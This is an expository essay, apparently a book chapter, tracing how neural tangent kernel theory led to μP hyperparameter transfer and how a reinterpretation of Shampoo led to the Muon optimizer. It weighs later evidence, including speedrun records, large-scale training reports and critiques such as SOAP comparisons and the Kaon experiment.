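Reddi and colleagues thought their correction mattered in practice. They reported that optimizers like Adam had failed to converge in some applications, such as tasks with very many possible outputs, where a few rare batches carry most of the information. By their analysis, AMSGrad should help when large gradients are both rare and informative. Apparently, either the eight benchmark tasks lacked such gradients or tuning compensated for them. The error did not weaken the case for using Adam on neural networks, because that case had rested on experiments from the start.

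Arjovsky and Bottou started from a problem practitioners already had, unstable GAN training. This made their work easier to test, because people could check whether training became more stable before settling whether the theory was right. They could also keep using the gradient penalty after learning that critics do not measure the Wasserstein distance. On most tasks, Adam had no comparable problem for AMSGrad to fix, so a correct theorem gave users little reason to switch.

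## Infinitely wide networks and the transfer of hyperparameters

Like AMSGrad, the next method came from a fault in earlier theoretical work. In 2018 three researchers worked out how neural networks train when their layers are infinitely wide. Much of the usefulness of real networks comes from learning features, which the networks in this theory could not do. Other researchers investigated why they could not, and what they found gave them a way to choose learning rates for large models by experimenting on small ones.

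### Why theorists study infinite width

The width of a layer is the number of units in it. Training starts from random weights, so a formula for what a network does must account for millions of random numbers. This is easier when the layers are wide. Each unit adds up signals from every unit in the previous layer, and a sum of very many random terms is predictable, just as the share of heads in a million coin flips is. At infinite width, many of the quantities that theorists want to calculate are no longer random.

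Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, used this limit to follow a network through training. When gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve the output on one example $x'$, the output on any other input $x$ changes too, because both depend on the same weights. For a small step, the size of this side effect is proportional to

$$K(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p},$$

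where $f$ is the network's output and the sum runs over all its weights $\theta_p$. This is the neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts the answer for a new input from the training examples, counting similar ones more heavily. In an ordinary network, $K$ changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width it no longer depends on the random starting weights and stays the same throughout training. Training such a network is therefore equivalent to running a kernel method.

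This helped explain why training works. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck. But squared error is convex in the outputs, and at infinite width the outputs follow a simple equation. The error splits into components that each shrink as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\lambda$ depends on the kernel. If every $\lambda$ is positive, the training error falls to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that this holds for inputs on a sphere, provided the network has at least one hidden layer and its nonlinear function is not a polynomial.

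Components with a large $\lambda$ disappear first. By the time a component with $\lambda=1$ has fallen to 0.7 per cent of its starting size, one with $\lambda=0.01$ is still at 95 per cent. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early to limit overfitting, but people were already doing that.

### Training without learning features

A network with one hidden layer of $n$ units shows what is missing. With the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used, its output is

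$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\phi(u_i x),$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function and the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at a size of about 1. The gradient for each $u_i$ contains the factor $1/\sqrt n$, so a training step moves $u_i$ by about $1/\sqrt n$. The effect on the output picks up the same factor again, which makes it about $1/n$ per unit. There are $n$ units and their effects add up, so the output changes by about 1. At a width of 10,000, each hidden unit changes by only about 0.01, and at infinite width the hidden units do not change at all. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

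A network's features are the values of its hidden units, and much of deep learning depends on learning good ones. Language models, for instance, first learn general features from large amounts of text and then adapt them to particular tasks. Yang and Hu (2020) proved in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that in the lazy limit, this kind of pretraining is no better for a new task than starting from random weights.

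They also compared the kernel with networks on two tasks. One was Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it. The kernel's numbers for American cities and states looked essentially random, while real networks separated the cities from the states more clearly as they got wider. The other was recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples of each. On both tasks the kernel did worse than an infinitely wide network that could learn features, and real networks came closer to that network's performance as they got wider.

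Both tasks depend heavily on features, so they are hard tests for a kernel. The gap may be smaller on other tasks. Jacot and colleagues mention earlier results in which related kernels did about as well as trained networks.

### Which scalings let features change

Yang and Hu found that the scaling was to blame, and not infinite width. A parametrization is the rule for how initial weight sizes and learning rates change with the size of the network. They described a large family of these rules with three kinds of exponent. In layer $l$ of a network of width $n$,

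$$W^l = n^{-a_l}\,w^l, \qquad w^l_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(0,\,n^{-2b_l}), \qquad \text{learning rate} = \eta\, n^{-c}.$$

Here $W^l$ is the matrix of weights the layer uses, $w^l$ holds the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mathcal N(0, n^{-2b_l})$ is the normal distribution from which their starting values are drawn. Some choices of exponents make the signals grow without limit as $n$ increases, and others leave the output unchanged by training. Yang and Hu excluded both kinds and proved that, at infinite width, every remaining choice either lets the features change by an amount that does not shrink with width or makes training equivalent to a fixed kernel method, but not both. The scaling that Jacot and colleagues used gives a kernel method, and so does the standard scaling in common software.

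A network with no nonlinear function, $f(x) = \big(\sum_i v_iu_i\big)x$, is enough to show the difficulty with the standard scaling, as *Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains. Each $u_i$ starts at about 1 and each $v_i$ at about $1/\sqrt n$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta s v_i$ to $u_i$ and $\eta s u_i$ to $v_i$, where $s$ depends on the error. The sum then becomes

$$\sum_i v_iu_i \;+\; \eta s\sum_i u_i^2 \;+\; \eta s\sum_i v_i^2 \;+\; \eta^2s^2\sum_i u_iv_i .$$

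The second term is about $\eta s n$, so the output explodes in wide networks unless $\eta$ shrinks as $1/n$. But with that $\eta$, each $u_i$ moves by only about $s/n^{3/2}$ and the features barely change, so no single learning rate suits both layers.

Yang and Hu's remedy, the maximal update parametrization or μP, starts the output weights $v_i$ at about $1/n$ and gives each layer its own learning rate. In this example the rates are proportional to $n$ for the $u_i$ and to $1/n$ for the $v_i$. The second and third terms are then both about $s$, and each $u_i$ changes by about $s$, whatever the width. The update is called maximal because every layer changes as much as it can without making the signals explode.

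### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Yang and Hu wanted an infinite-width limit in which networks could learn features. They and several colleagues later developed the idea for practical use in *Tensor Programs V*. If a given learning rate changes the features by the same amount at every width, the best learning rate should also be about the same at every width. Hyperparameter transfer therefore consists of tuning a small proxy model, which takes little compute, and copying its hyperparameters to the large one.

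They also derived the rules for Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\alpha$ regardless of the gradient's size. A unit in a hidden layer adds up $n$ inputs. If the weight changes line up with the inputs, the unit's total changes by about $n\alpha$, so $\alpha$ has to be proportional to $1/n$ to keep that change from growing with width. Suppose 0.01 is the best rate at width 256. At width 8,192, which is 32 times as wide, the rate for hidden layers should be 0.01/32, or 0.0003125. The product $n\alpha$ is 2.56 in both cases. Keeping the rate at 0.01 would raise it to about 82.

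| Layer | Learning rate at width 256 | Learning rate at width 8,192 | Change in initial variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (embedding) | 0.01 | 0.01 | none |
| Hidden | 0.01 | 0.0003125 | divided by 32 |
| Output | 0.01 | 0.0003125 | divided by 1,024 |

In a language model, the input layer is the embedding, a table with one row of numbers for each token. The model looks up a row instead of adding up $n$ terms, so the embedding's learning rate stays the same.

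*Tensor Programs V* compares transfer with direct tuning on translation from German to English, using the same amount of computing for each. The researchers tried 5 settings on the full model for direct tuning, and 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide for transfer. Over 25 repetitions of each search, the median score was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for transfer, on a standard scale where higher is better. When the researchers copied settings from the proxy without μP, training diverged.

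They then tuned a proxy with 13 million weights and transferred the settings to two sizes of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The larger one, with 350 million weights, had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. All the tuning together took about as much compute as training the larger BERT once. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, they used a proxy with 40 million, and tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. The resulting model performed about as well as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

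The GPT-3 comparison is weaker evidence than the other two. The researchers retrained the original model as a baseline, but found after the experiments that it used an older form of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, than their own model did. They had also trained their own model with more precise arithmetic, because it kept diverging at lower precision. Some of the gain may come from these differences.

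### Doubts about the theory

The theory describes the limit of infinite width with a fixed number of training steps, but real training runs have many more steps than units in a layer. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that if the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of weights, as is common, the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the width.

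The claim that the best learning rate converges as networks get wider rested on heuristic arguments until *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025). For transfer to save compute, the best learning rate must also converge at a small width, while the model keeps improving as it gets wider. *Tensor Programs V* calls this combination a puzzle and leaves it open. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) gives artificial examples in which the best setting converges but transfer saves little compute. It conjectures that useful transfer also needs low-dimensional structure in the way real networks train.

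Yang, Hu and their colleagues also argued that μP should be the only parametrization that allows transfer across widths. But in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained tens of thousands of language models, with up to 26.8 billion weights, and found that all four parametrizations they tried allowed transfer when each type of layer had its own learning rate. With Adam and these per-layer rates, the standard parametrization did better than μP and the other two.

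The $1/n$ rule for hidden layers assumes that weight changes line up with the inputs, which they questioned. If the two were unrelated, the $n$ terms would partly cancel and their sum would grow only as $\sqrt n$, so a rate proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would work. In the example above, the rate at width 8,192 would be 0.0018 instead of 0.0003. When Everett and colleagues measured the alignment, it was usually between these two extremes and changed a great deal during training.

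These results refute the uniqueness claim, but much of the practical advice still holds. In Everett and colleagues' best recipe, the learning rate stays constant for the embedding and falls as $1/n$ for the hidden and output layers, as μP prescribes for Adam. The main difference is that the output weights start larger.

Kalra and Barkeshli traced nearly all of μP's advantage over a standard parametrization to the learning rate of the embedding. They trained models with all 16 combinations of four differences between the two. Raising the embedding's learning rate in the standard version made it about as good as μP, and lowering it in μP brought back the standard version's unstable training. They used one random seed per setting and models of up to about a billion weights. Their standard version also divided the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, so the experiment does not test whether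 that part of μP matters. *Tensor Programs V* had already warned that lowering the learning rate for the whole network would leave the embeddings of wide models almost untrained. The theory therefore identified the right problem, along with others that seem to matter less.

### Weight decay

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) posed a more serious challenge. In AdamW, weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each training step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay setting. After a while, this shrinking balances the growth from gradient steps, and the size of each update relative to the weights is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$.

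When μP lowers $\eta$ for a wider network, one can leave $\lambda$ alone or raise it to keep $\eta\lambda$ constant. In the earlier example, the second option raises $\lambda$ from 0.1 at width 256 to 3.2 at width 8,192. According to the theory, relative updates should be smaller in wider networks, which favours leaving $\lambda$ alone. Yet several groups had found that learning rates transfer well only if $\eta\lambda$ stays constant, and Kosson and colleagues confirmed this on language models with a billion weights.

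They explained it by measuring alignment during training. The pattern that μP assumes held only briefly at the start. After that, a given relative change in the weights had about the same effect at every width, so wide and narrow networks needed relative updates of the same size, which weight decay produced. One reason is that the theory suits batches that are small compared with the width, whereas these batches contained about a million tokens and the layers had at most a few thousand inputs.

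On this account, μP mainly makes the first updates of a wide network smaller, much like a warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping μP's scaling and adding a slower, exponential warmup. Learning rates then transferred well, although the warmup might need tuning and training was less stable at high learning rates. An ordinary linear warmup did not work as well, even when it lasted half the run.

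Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments provide a partial reply. Some of their parametrizations transferred reliably without weight decay, and adding it did not fix the unstable ones. It also raised the final loss in runs of fixed length. So transfer does not always require weight decay, though Kosson and colleagues have the better explanation of why $\eta\lambda$ should stay constant. They still consider μP valid in practice, provided one adjusts the weight decay with it.

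### Depth

μP concerns width, but large models usually have more layers too. *Tensor Programs V* found that some settings transferred across depth and others, such as the size of the initial weights, did not. *Don't be lazy* (2025) extends the rules to depth with a method called CompleteP. Transformers, like residual networks, add the output of a branch to the signal at every block. If the large model is $m$ times as deep as the proxy, block $\ell$ becomes

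$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + m^{-\alpha} f_\ell(x_\ell).$$

An exponent of $\alpha=\tfrac12$ would suit branches whose contributions are unrelated, because $L$ unrelated terms add up to about $\sqrt L$. CompleteP uses $\alpha=1$, which suits contributions that all point in the same direction, as Fixup assumed they do. CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8 per cent less compute in a 32-layer model and 34.4 per cent less in a 179-layer model. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, both models did worse than with μP.

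Plain μP can fail when depth changes. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate from a small image model worked well on three larger ones of similar depth, but not on a much deeper one. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) gives rules for increasing width and depth together, and reports experiments on language models of up to 32 layers and a width of 2,048. These runs used only about 300 million tokens, far fewer than commercial training uses.

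### Use in large training runs

Companies rarely publish their training recipes in full, so outsiders don't know how widely they use μP. Kosson and colleagues list Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A, both from 2025, among the language models trained with variants of it. For Llama 4, Meta used an internal technique called MetaP, which is probably similar, and configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that xAI used μP too.

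The best-documented recent case is a model with 155 billion weights from the Korean company Kakao, described in *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so only 17 billion weights are active for any one token. *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts* (Małaśnicki, Ciebiera and colleagues, 2025) had already derived a version of μP for such models. Kim and colleagues compared four widths, using the Muon optimizer and keeping the number of layers fixed. The same learning rate was best at all four widths with μP, but the best rate shifted without it.

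The theory did not specify how the learning rate should depend on the amount of training text, so they trained small proxy models, fitted a line to the best rates, and extended it to 10 trillion tokens. The final run used about 98 times as much compute as these proxy runs combined. It was stable and produced a good model, which suggests that the learning rate was reasonable. To show that it was the best, they would have had to repeat a very expensive run with other rates.

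Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, made a direct comparison on smaller models, and μP lost. They trained mixture-of-experts models with between 550 million and 3 billion weights and fitted a formula for the best overall learning rate:

$$\eta = 38.46\; N^{-0.2219}\, D^{-0.3509},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Doubling the text lowers the rate by about 22 per cent, and doubling the model lowers it by about 14 per cent. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the model with the fitted rate did clearly better on English and Chinese exam questions than the one with transferred settings. Their version of μP combined rules from several papers for width, weight decay and training length, so it is hard to tell which one failed.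 But they also searched for separate learning rates for the embedding and other parts of the model, and found no gain over a single good rate. This is difficult to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's findings.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* counts hyperparameter transfer among the practical benefits theory has already brought. The order of events supports this, since the kernel theory came first, then the diagnosis of its defect, then a method its inventors had not been looking for. Zhou and colleagues' formula shows that people can find a good overall learning rate by experiment alone. Experiment would have been less likely to lead them to separate rules for each type of layer, because most models used one learning rate throughout. If Zhou and colleagues are right that these separate rules bring no gain in large models, the theory's main practical contribution is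 reducing the compute needed for tuning.

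## Muon: an optimizer that followed from reinterpreting older ones

Kakao trained its model with Muon, an optimizer introduced by Keller Jordan. The method followed the explanation more quickly than in any other case so far. In September 2024 two researchers at MIT published a new interpretation of an existing optimizer, Shampoo. On 4 October Jordan posted the definition of Muon, which is close to a stripped-down Shampoo, and on 15 October it set a speed record for training a small language model. Several companies have since used it to train very large ones. But experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the MIT interpretation does not explain why Muon works.

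### Steepest descent under a norm

The weights of a layer form a matrix $W$, and the gradient is a matrix $G$ of the same shape. People often describe gradient descent as taking the steepest way down, but which way is steepest depends on how one measures the size of a step. A rule for measuring it is called a norm. In the formulation of Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, steepest descent under a norm means choosing the step $\Delta W$ that minimizes

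$$\langle G, \Delta W\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Delta W\|^2 .$$

The first term is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices, and it gives the change in the loss to first order. The second term penalizes large steps. If the norm is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squared entries), the best step is a multiple of $-G$, which is gradient descent.

Adam corresponds to another norm. With its averaging switched off ($\beta_1=\beta_2=0$), it keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, as it always does at its first step. This is steepest descent when the size of a step is measured by its largest entry. Under that norm, moving every weight as far as the one that moves most doesn't make the step any larger, so the loss falls fastest if all the weights move by the same amount, each in its own downhill direction. Other researchers had already noticed this about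 Adam, and Bernstein and Newhouse's main new result concerned Shampoo.

### Shampoo without its memory

Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced Shampoo in 2018. It keeps two running totals for each layer and uses them to rescale the gradient from both sides:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + G_tG_t^\top,\qquad R_t = R_{t-1}+G_t^\top G_t,\qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, L_t^{-1/4}\,G_t\,R_t^{-1/4}.$$

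Shampoo's inventors derived it from AdaGrad and the theory of convex losses, and later researchers described it as an approximation to methods that use second derivatives. A variant won one track of AlgoPerf, a 2024 competition between training methods, but Shampoo took a lot of computation to run.

Bernstein and Newhouse asked what remains if Shampoo forgets all earlier steps, so that $L$ and $R$ contain only the current gradient. Any matrix can be written as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition. The columns of $V$ are directions in the layer's input, the columns of $U$ are matching directions in its output, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which give the strength of each pair. Then $GG^\top = U\Sigma^2U^\top$, and the update becomes

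$$(GG^\top)^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^\top G)^{-1/4} = U\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top = UV^\top .$$

All the singular values have become 1. This operation is called orthogonalizing the gradient.

If a gradient matrix has 3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gradient descent moves 30 times as far in the first direction as in the second. Shampoo, when it uses only the current gradient, multiplies the 3 by $9^{-1/4}$ twice and the 0.1 by $0.01^{-1/4}$ twice. This is the same as dividing each entry by itself, so both become 1 and Shampoo moves equally far in both directions.

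Sign descent would give the same answer here, but only because the matrix is diagonal. If one rotates the inputs and outputs by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.55 & 1.45\\ 1.45 & 1.55\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four signs are positive, so sign descent takes a step with four equal entries. That matrix has singular values 2 and 0, so the weaker direction gets no step. Orthogonalizing still gives both directions a step of 1. Adam treats the weights as a list of separate numbers, while Shampoo uses their arrangement in a matrix.

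The orthogonalized step is also a steepest descent step under the spectral norm. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. If a step's spectral norm is limited to 1, the scaled gradient in the diagonal example has entries 1 and 0.033 and lowers the loss by about 3.003 to first order, while the orthogonalized step lowers it by 3.1. The difference is small because the example has only one weak direction. With one singular value of 3 and a hundred of 0.1, the scaled gradient lowers the loss by about 3.3 and the orthogonalized step lowers it by 13.

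Bernstein and Newhouse also offered a reason for choosing this norm. For a model with a single layer, no nonlinear function and squared error, they proved that

$$\mathcal L(W+\Delta W)\;\le\;\mathcal L(W)+\langle G,\Delta W\rangle+\frac12\,\frac{d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{out}}}\,\|\Delta W\|_{\text{spectral}}^2,$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and each input vector has length $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$. The step that minimizes the right-hand side is the orthogonalized one. This bound is more useful than the margin bound in boosting, because the two sides are equal when $\Delta W$ is zero. Any step that brings the right-hand side below the current loss must therefore lower the loss itself. But the proof covers one linear layer, and networks have many layers that are not linear.

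Researchers had orthogonalized gradients before Muon. In 2015, David Carlson and colleagues did it for restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network, and they too started by minimizing an upper bound. In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried it on ordinary networks with a method called Orthogonal-SGDM. Well-tuned gradient descent with momentum outperformed it in their own experiments, and Orthogonal-SGDM attracted little notice.

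### From the formula to Muon

Computing a singular value decomposition for every layer at every step is far too slow. An appendix to Bernstein and Newhouse's paper recommended a shortcut for Shampoo, the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. One divides $G$ by its ordinary length, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats

$$X \;\leftarrow\; aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X .$$

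Each repetition leaves $U$ and $V$ alone and replaces every singular value $x$ by $ax+bx^3+cx^5$. With suitable constants, all of them move towards 1.

Jordan searched for constants that raise small singular values quickly and chose $a=3.4445$, $b=-4.7750$ and $c=2.0315$. In the diagonal example, these constants produce the following values.

| Repetition | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
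|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.13 |

Muon stops after five repetitions. The values never settle at 1, and in this example the direction that began 30 times weaker ends up with the larger step. Jordan found that errors of up to about 0.3 did not hurt training, so he accepted them in exchange for speed. By his estimate, the whole procedure adds less than 1 per cent to the arithmetic of a typical training run. It also works with the low-precision numbers that modern chips handle fastest, while Shampoo's inverse roots need higher precision.

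Muon stands for "momentum orthogonalized by Newton–Schulz". The optimizer keeps a running sum of gradients, orthogonalizes it, and moves the weights by the learning rate times the result. Muon differs slightly from steepest descent, as Li and Hong (2025) point out in *A Note on the Convergence of Muon*. Exact steepest descent also multiplies the step by the sum of the singular values, which is 3.1 in the example, so its steps shrink as the gradient shrinks. Muon's steps stay the same size unless someone lowers the learning rate. Li and Hong proved that both versions converge under standard assumptions, though their proof for the exact version needed large batches to reduce the error from noise. Neither proof shows that Muon is faster than Adam.

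Jordan credits Bernstein and Newhouse with sending him their paper, and says that Bernstein had been posting about steepest descent under the spectral norm for several months before that. Bernstein also told him that the constants in an early version could be improved. So the explanation came before the method, and it supplied both the operation and a practical way to compute it.

Much of the rest of Muon's design came from trial and error. Muon adds up gradients before orthogonalizing, whereas Orthogonal-SGDM added them up afterwards, and Jordan found that his order worked better. Nesterov momentum, a variant that gives extra weight to the newest gradient, also worked better. Vlado Boza found by experiment that Muon does better in transformers when it treats the three matrices of the attention mechanism separately. Muon leaves some layers to AdamW, including the embedding and the output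 layer. A related theory of norms, like μP, gives a reason to treat the embedding differently, but Jordan knew of no such reason for the output layer, where AdamW performed better in practice.

### Speedruns as evidence

Jordan thought that most new optimizers had appeared to beat AdamW only because their inventors had tuned AdamW badly. He argued that companies spend billions of dollars training large models and would adopt an optimizer that was really faster, but they had almost never adopted a new one. He proposed judging methods by competition. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which Prime Intellect describes as a community benchmark by Jordan, people compete to train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as fast as they can.

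A new record has to beat the old one, which rivals have already tuned. If a winning entry uses an optimizer that adds computation without helping, the next person can take the record by dropping it. Switching from AdamW to Muon made training 1.35 times as fast. Seven researchers then set the next 12 records, all using Muon.

This is better evidence than the usual benchmark table, but it gets weaker as the records accumulate. Contestants build on the previous winner's recipe, so after a few rounds the other settings suit Muon. Removing Muon might slow training even if AdamW could do as well with a recipe designed around AdamW. Rahimi and Recht had made the same point about networks, which people select to suit their optimizers. The first record does not have this problem, because it came from using Muon in a recipe that people had developed with AdamW.

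A newer track of the contest isolates the optimizer. Prime Intellect explains that the model, data and architecture are fixed, and contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest steps, with a statistical test to rule out lucky random seeds. The *Leaderboard* shows that Jordan, who invented Muon, entered the first baseline for its rival AdamW in April 2026, at 5,625 steps. Anyone who can tune AdamW better can replace that baseline.

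### Large models and tuned baselines

When Jordan wrote up Muon, he did not know whether it would work for models with more than 20 billion weights trained on more than a trillion tokens, but it has since worked at that scale. NVIDIA reports that Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two leading open models, were trained with Muon. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights, trained with Muon on 17 trillion tokens with no spikes in the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon in most parts of the model, with ten repetitions of the iteration instead of five, and cites faster convergence and better stability as the reasons for choosing it.

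A successful run shows that Muon works at that size, but measuring its gain over AdamW requires an equally good AdamW run. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison of this kind in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. Their first finding supports Jordan's complaint. Several earlier studies, many of which claimed a twofold gain over AdamW, had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million weights.

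No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned baseline. Muon and the other methods that treat weights as matrices did best, at about 1.3 times the baseline's speed for models of up to half a billion weights, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. These speedups are measured in tokens needed to reach a given loss, so they leave out the extra time each step takes. Muon led when there were few tokens per weight, but two other matrix methods, Kron and SOAP, overtook it when models were trained on eight times the usual amount of text.

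If the gain kept shrinking at that rate, Muon would be no use for the models that companies now train with it. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested it at NVIDIA on much larger models, with up to 72 billion weights and trillions of training tokens. Muon and SOAP both beat AdamW throughout, and an improved SOAP was slightly ahead of Muon. They set the learning rates by matching the typical size of each optimizer's updates. This makes the steps comparable but doesn't guarantee that AdamW had its best settings. Wen and colleagues had warned that even similar optimizers can need very different settings.

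Batch size probably explains part of the disagreement. Khona and colleagues used batches of up to 100 million tokens, and AdamW got worse at that size while the other two did not. Wen and colleagues used batches starting at 0.4 million. Another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, used batches of 0.1 million tokens or fewer in its most thorough tests, and two refinements of Adam beat Muon in those tests. So Muon seems to be most useful to people who spread training over many chips and therefore need large batches. It also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two.

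### Does the spectral norm explain the gain?

Muon clearly works, even if the early figures were too high. If it works because the spectral norm is the right way to measure a step, an optimizer that follows that norm more closely should do better than Muon.

Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, compared tuned versions of several matrix methods and found that SOAP made the most progress per step, even though Muon's updates had more equal singular values. SOAP uses Shampoo's totals to rotate the gradient into new coordinates, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back. In a blog post with the same title, Frans (2025) reports that the singular values of Muon's updates were almost exactly 1, while SOAP's had a spread of around 2 to 3 and Adam's about 12.

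They traced the difference to what they call variance adaptation, Adam's use of past gradients to shrink the updates to a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign. Sign descent and Muon both lack it. When they compared pairs of optimizers that differed only in this respect, the adaptive one performed better every time. Adding variance adaptation to Muon, in a variant called AdaMuon, helped almost as much as switching from Adam to Muon. NorMuon, a similar variant, has since become part of the speedrun recipe.

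This result casts doubt on the first step of the reinterpretation, in which Bernstein and Newhouse switched off the averaging to reveal the underlying norm. They said that the exact role of the averaging was still unclear, and it turns out to account for a good part of what these optimizers do.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, tested the other half of the idea, that all singular values should become equal. They raised each singular value to a power $p$, where $p=1$ leaves the values unchanged and $p=0$ sets them all to 1, as in Muon. They applied this to plain momentum and to Adam's update, and tuned the learning rate for each combination. The table gives the final loss of a 124-million-weight model on held-out text.

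| Power $p$ | Applied to momentum | Applied to Adam's update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.092 (momentum alone) | 2.871 (Adam) |
| 1/2 | 2.895 | 2.870 |
| 1/4 | 2.876 | 2.872 |
| 0 | 2.887 (Muon) | 2.879 |

Evening out the singular values helped momentum a lot, but doing so partially worked better than doing so fully. It had almost no effect on Adam, which finished ahead of Muon. These runs covered one small model and had no weight decay, which most large training runs use, so they are weak evidence about which optimizer to choose in practice, but more informative about the explanation. Large singular directions may carry useful information that Muon discards, and small ones may be mostly noise, which it amplifies.

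A defender of the geometric view can accommodate this. *Muon^p* (2026) derives the powers in between as steepest descent under other norms. The Schatten $q$-norm adds up the $q$-th powers of the singular values and takes the $q$-th root, and steepest descent under it raises the singular values to the power $p$, where $q=1+1/p$. Ordinary length is the case $q=2$, and the spectral norm is the limit as $q$ goes to infinity. For $p=\tfrac14$ the right norm would be $q=5$. On this view, Bernstein and Newhouse had the right framework but chose the wrong norm.

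### Random singular values

In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) looked for the best member of that family but ended up rejecting the framework. They studied updates of the form $(GG^\top)^{-c}G$, which turn each singular value $\sigma$ into $\sigma^{1-2c}$. Gradient descent is $c=0$ and Muon is $c=\tfrac12$. On GPT-2, the best values of $c$ were above $\tfrac12$, which makes the exponent negative and so reverses the order of the singular values. With $c=\tfrac23$, the weak direction in the diagonal example gets a step three times as large as the strong one.

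Steepest descent cannot produce such a step under any norm that depends only on the singular values and treats them all alike. If a step moves further along a weak direction than along a strong one, swapping the two amounts leaves the norm unchanged and lowers the loss more, so the original step was not the steepest. Muon with five repetitions can also move further along a weaker direction, so it is not exactly steepest descent under any of these norms either.

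Then they built Kaon, an optimizer they call absurd. It keeps $U$ and $V$ but replaces the singular values with what amounts to random positive numbers. Its iteration is much like Muon's, except that the constants make the values jump around chaotically instead of approaching 1. In the main comparison, they tried 16 pairs of learning rates for each optimizer and averaged the final runs over three random seeds. Kaon closely matched Muon. Deleting the largest singular values improved on gradient descent but still performed worse than Muon.

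Volkan Cevher, who has worked on spectral methods since Carlson's 2015 papers, was not persuaded. He describes Kaon as "basically Muon/lmo + spectral noise" in *This is like a good stress test for optimizers* (Cevher, 2026), where "lmo" is the steepest-descent calculation. Kaon keeps the gradient's singular vectors and randomizes only the positive weights on them. If those weights all have the same average, the average update is a multiple of $UV^\top$, which is Muon's update. Over thousands of steps, much of the noise cancels.

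That is a good answer to Kaon, and it makes the experiment less surprising than the name "absurd" suggests. But it doesn't cover the updates that reverse the order, because their average is not $UV^\top$, and it doesn't explain why SOAP beats Muon despite having less even singular values. Only a weaker claim survives, that an optimizer should respect the matrix structure of the weights and stop a few strong directions from dominating. Many rules do this, including the one derived from the spectral norm.

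Shumaylov and colleagues think the real advantage lies in the learning rate. Ignoring noise, the best learning rate for a step is $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that step. In a simplified model where they could calculate this rate, gradient descent made more progress than spectral descent when each used its ideal rate at every step. But the ideal rate for gradient descent varied too much between steps to follow in practice. For spectral descent it stayed almost constant, so a single fixed rate was nearly ideal throughout. They tested only this model and GPT-2, and they concede that the quantities in their account can be measured only after the fact.

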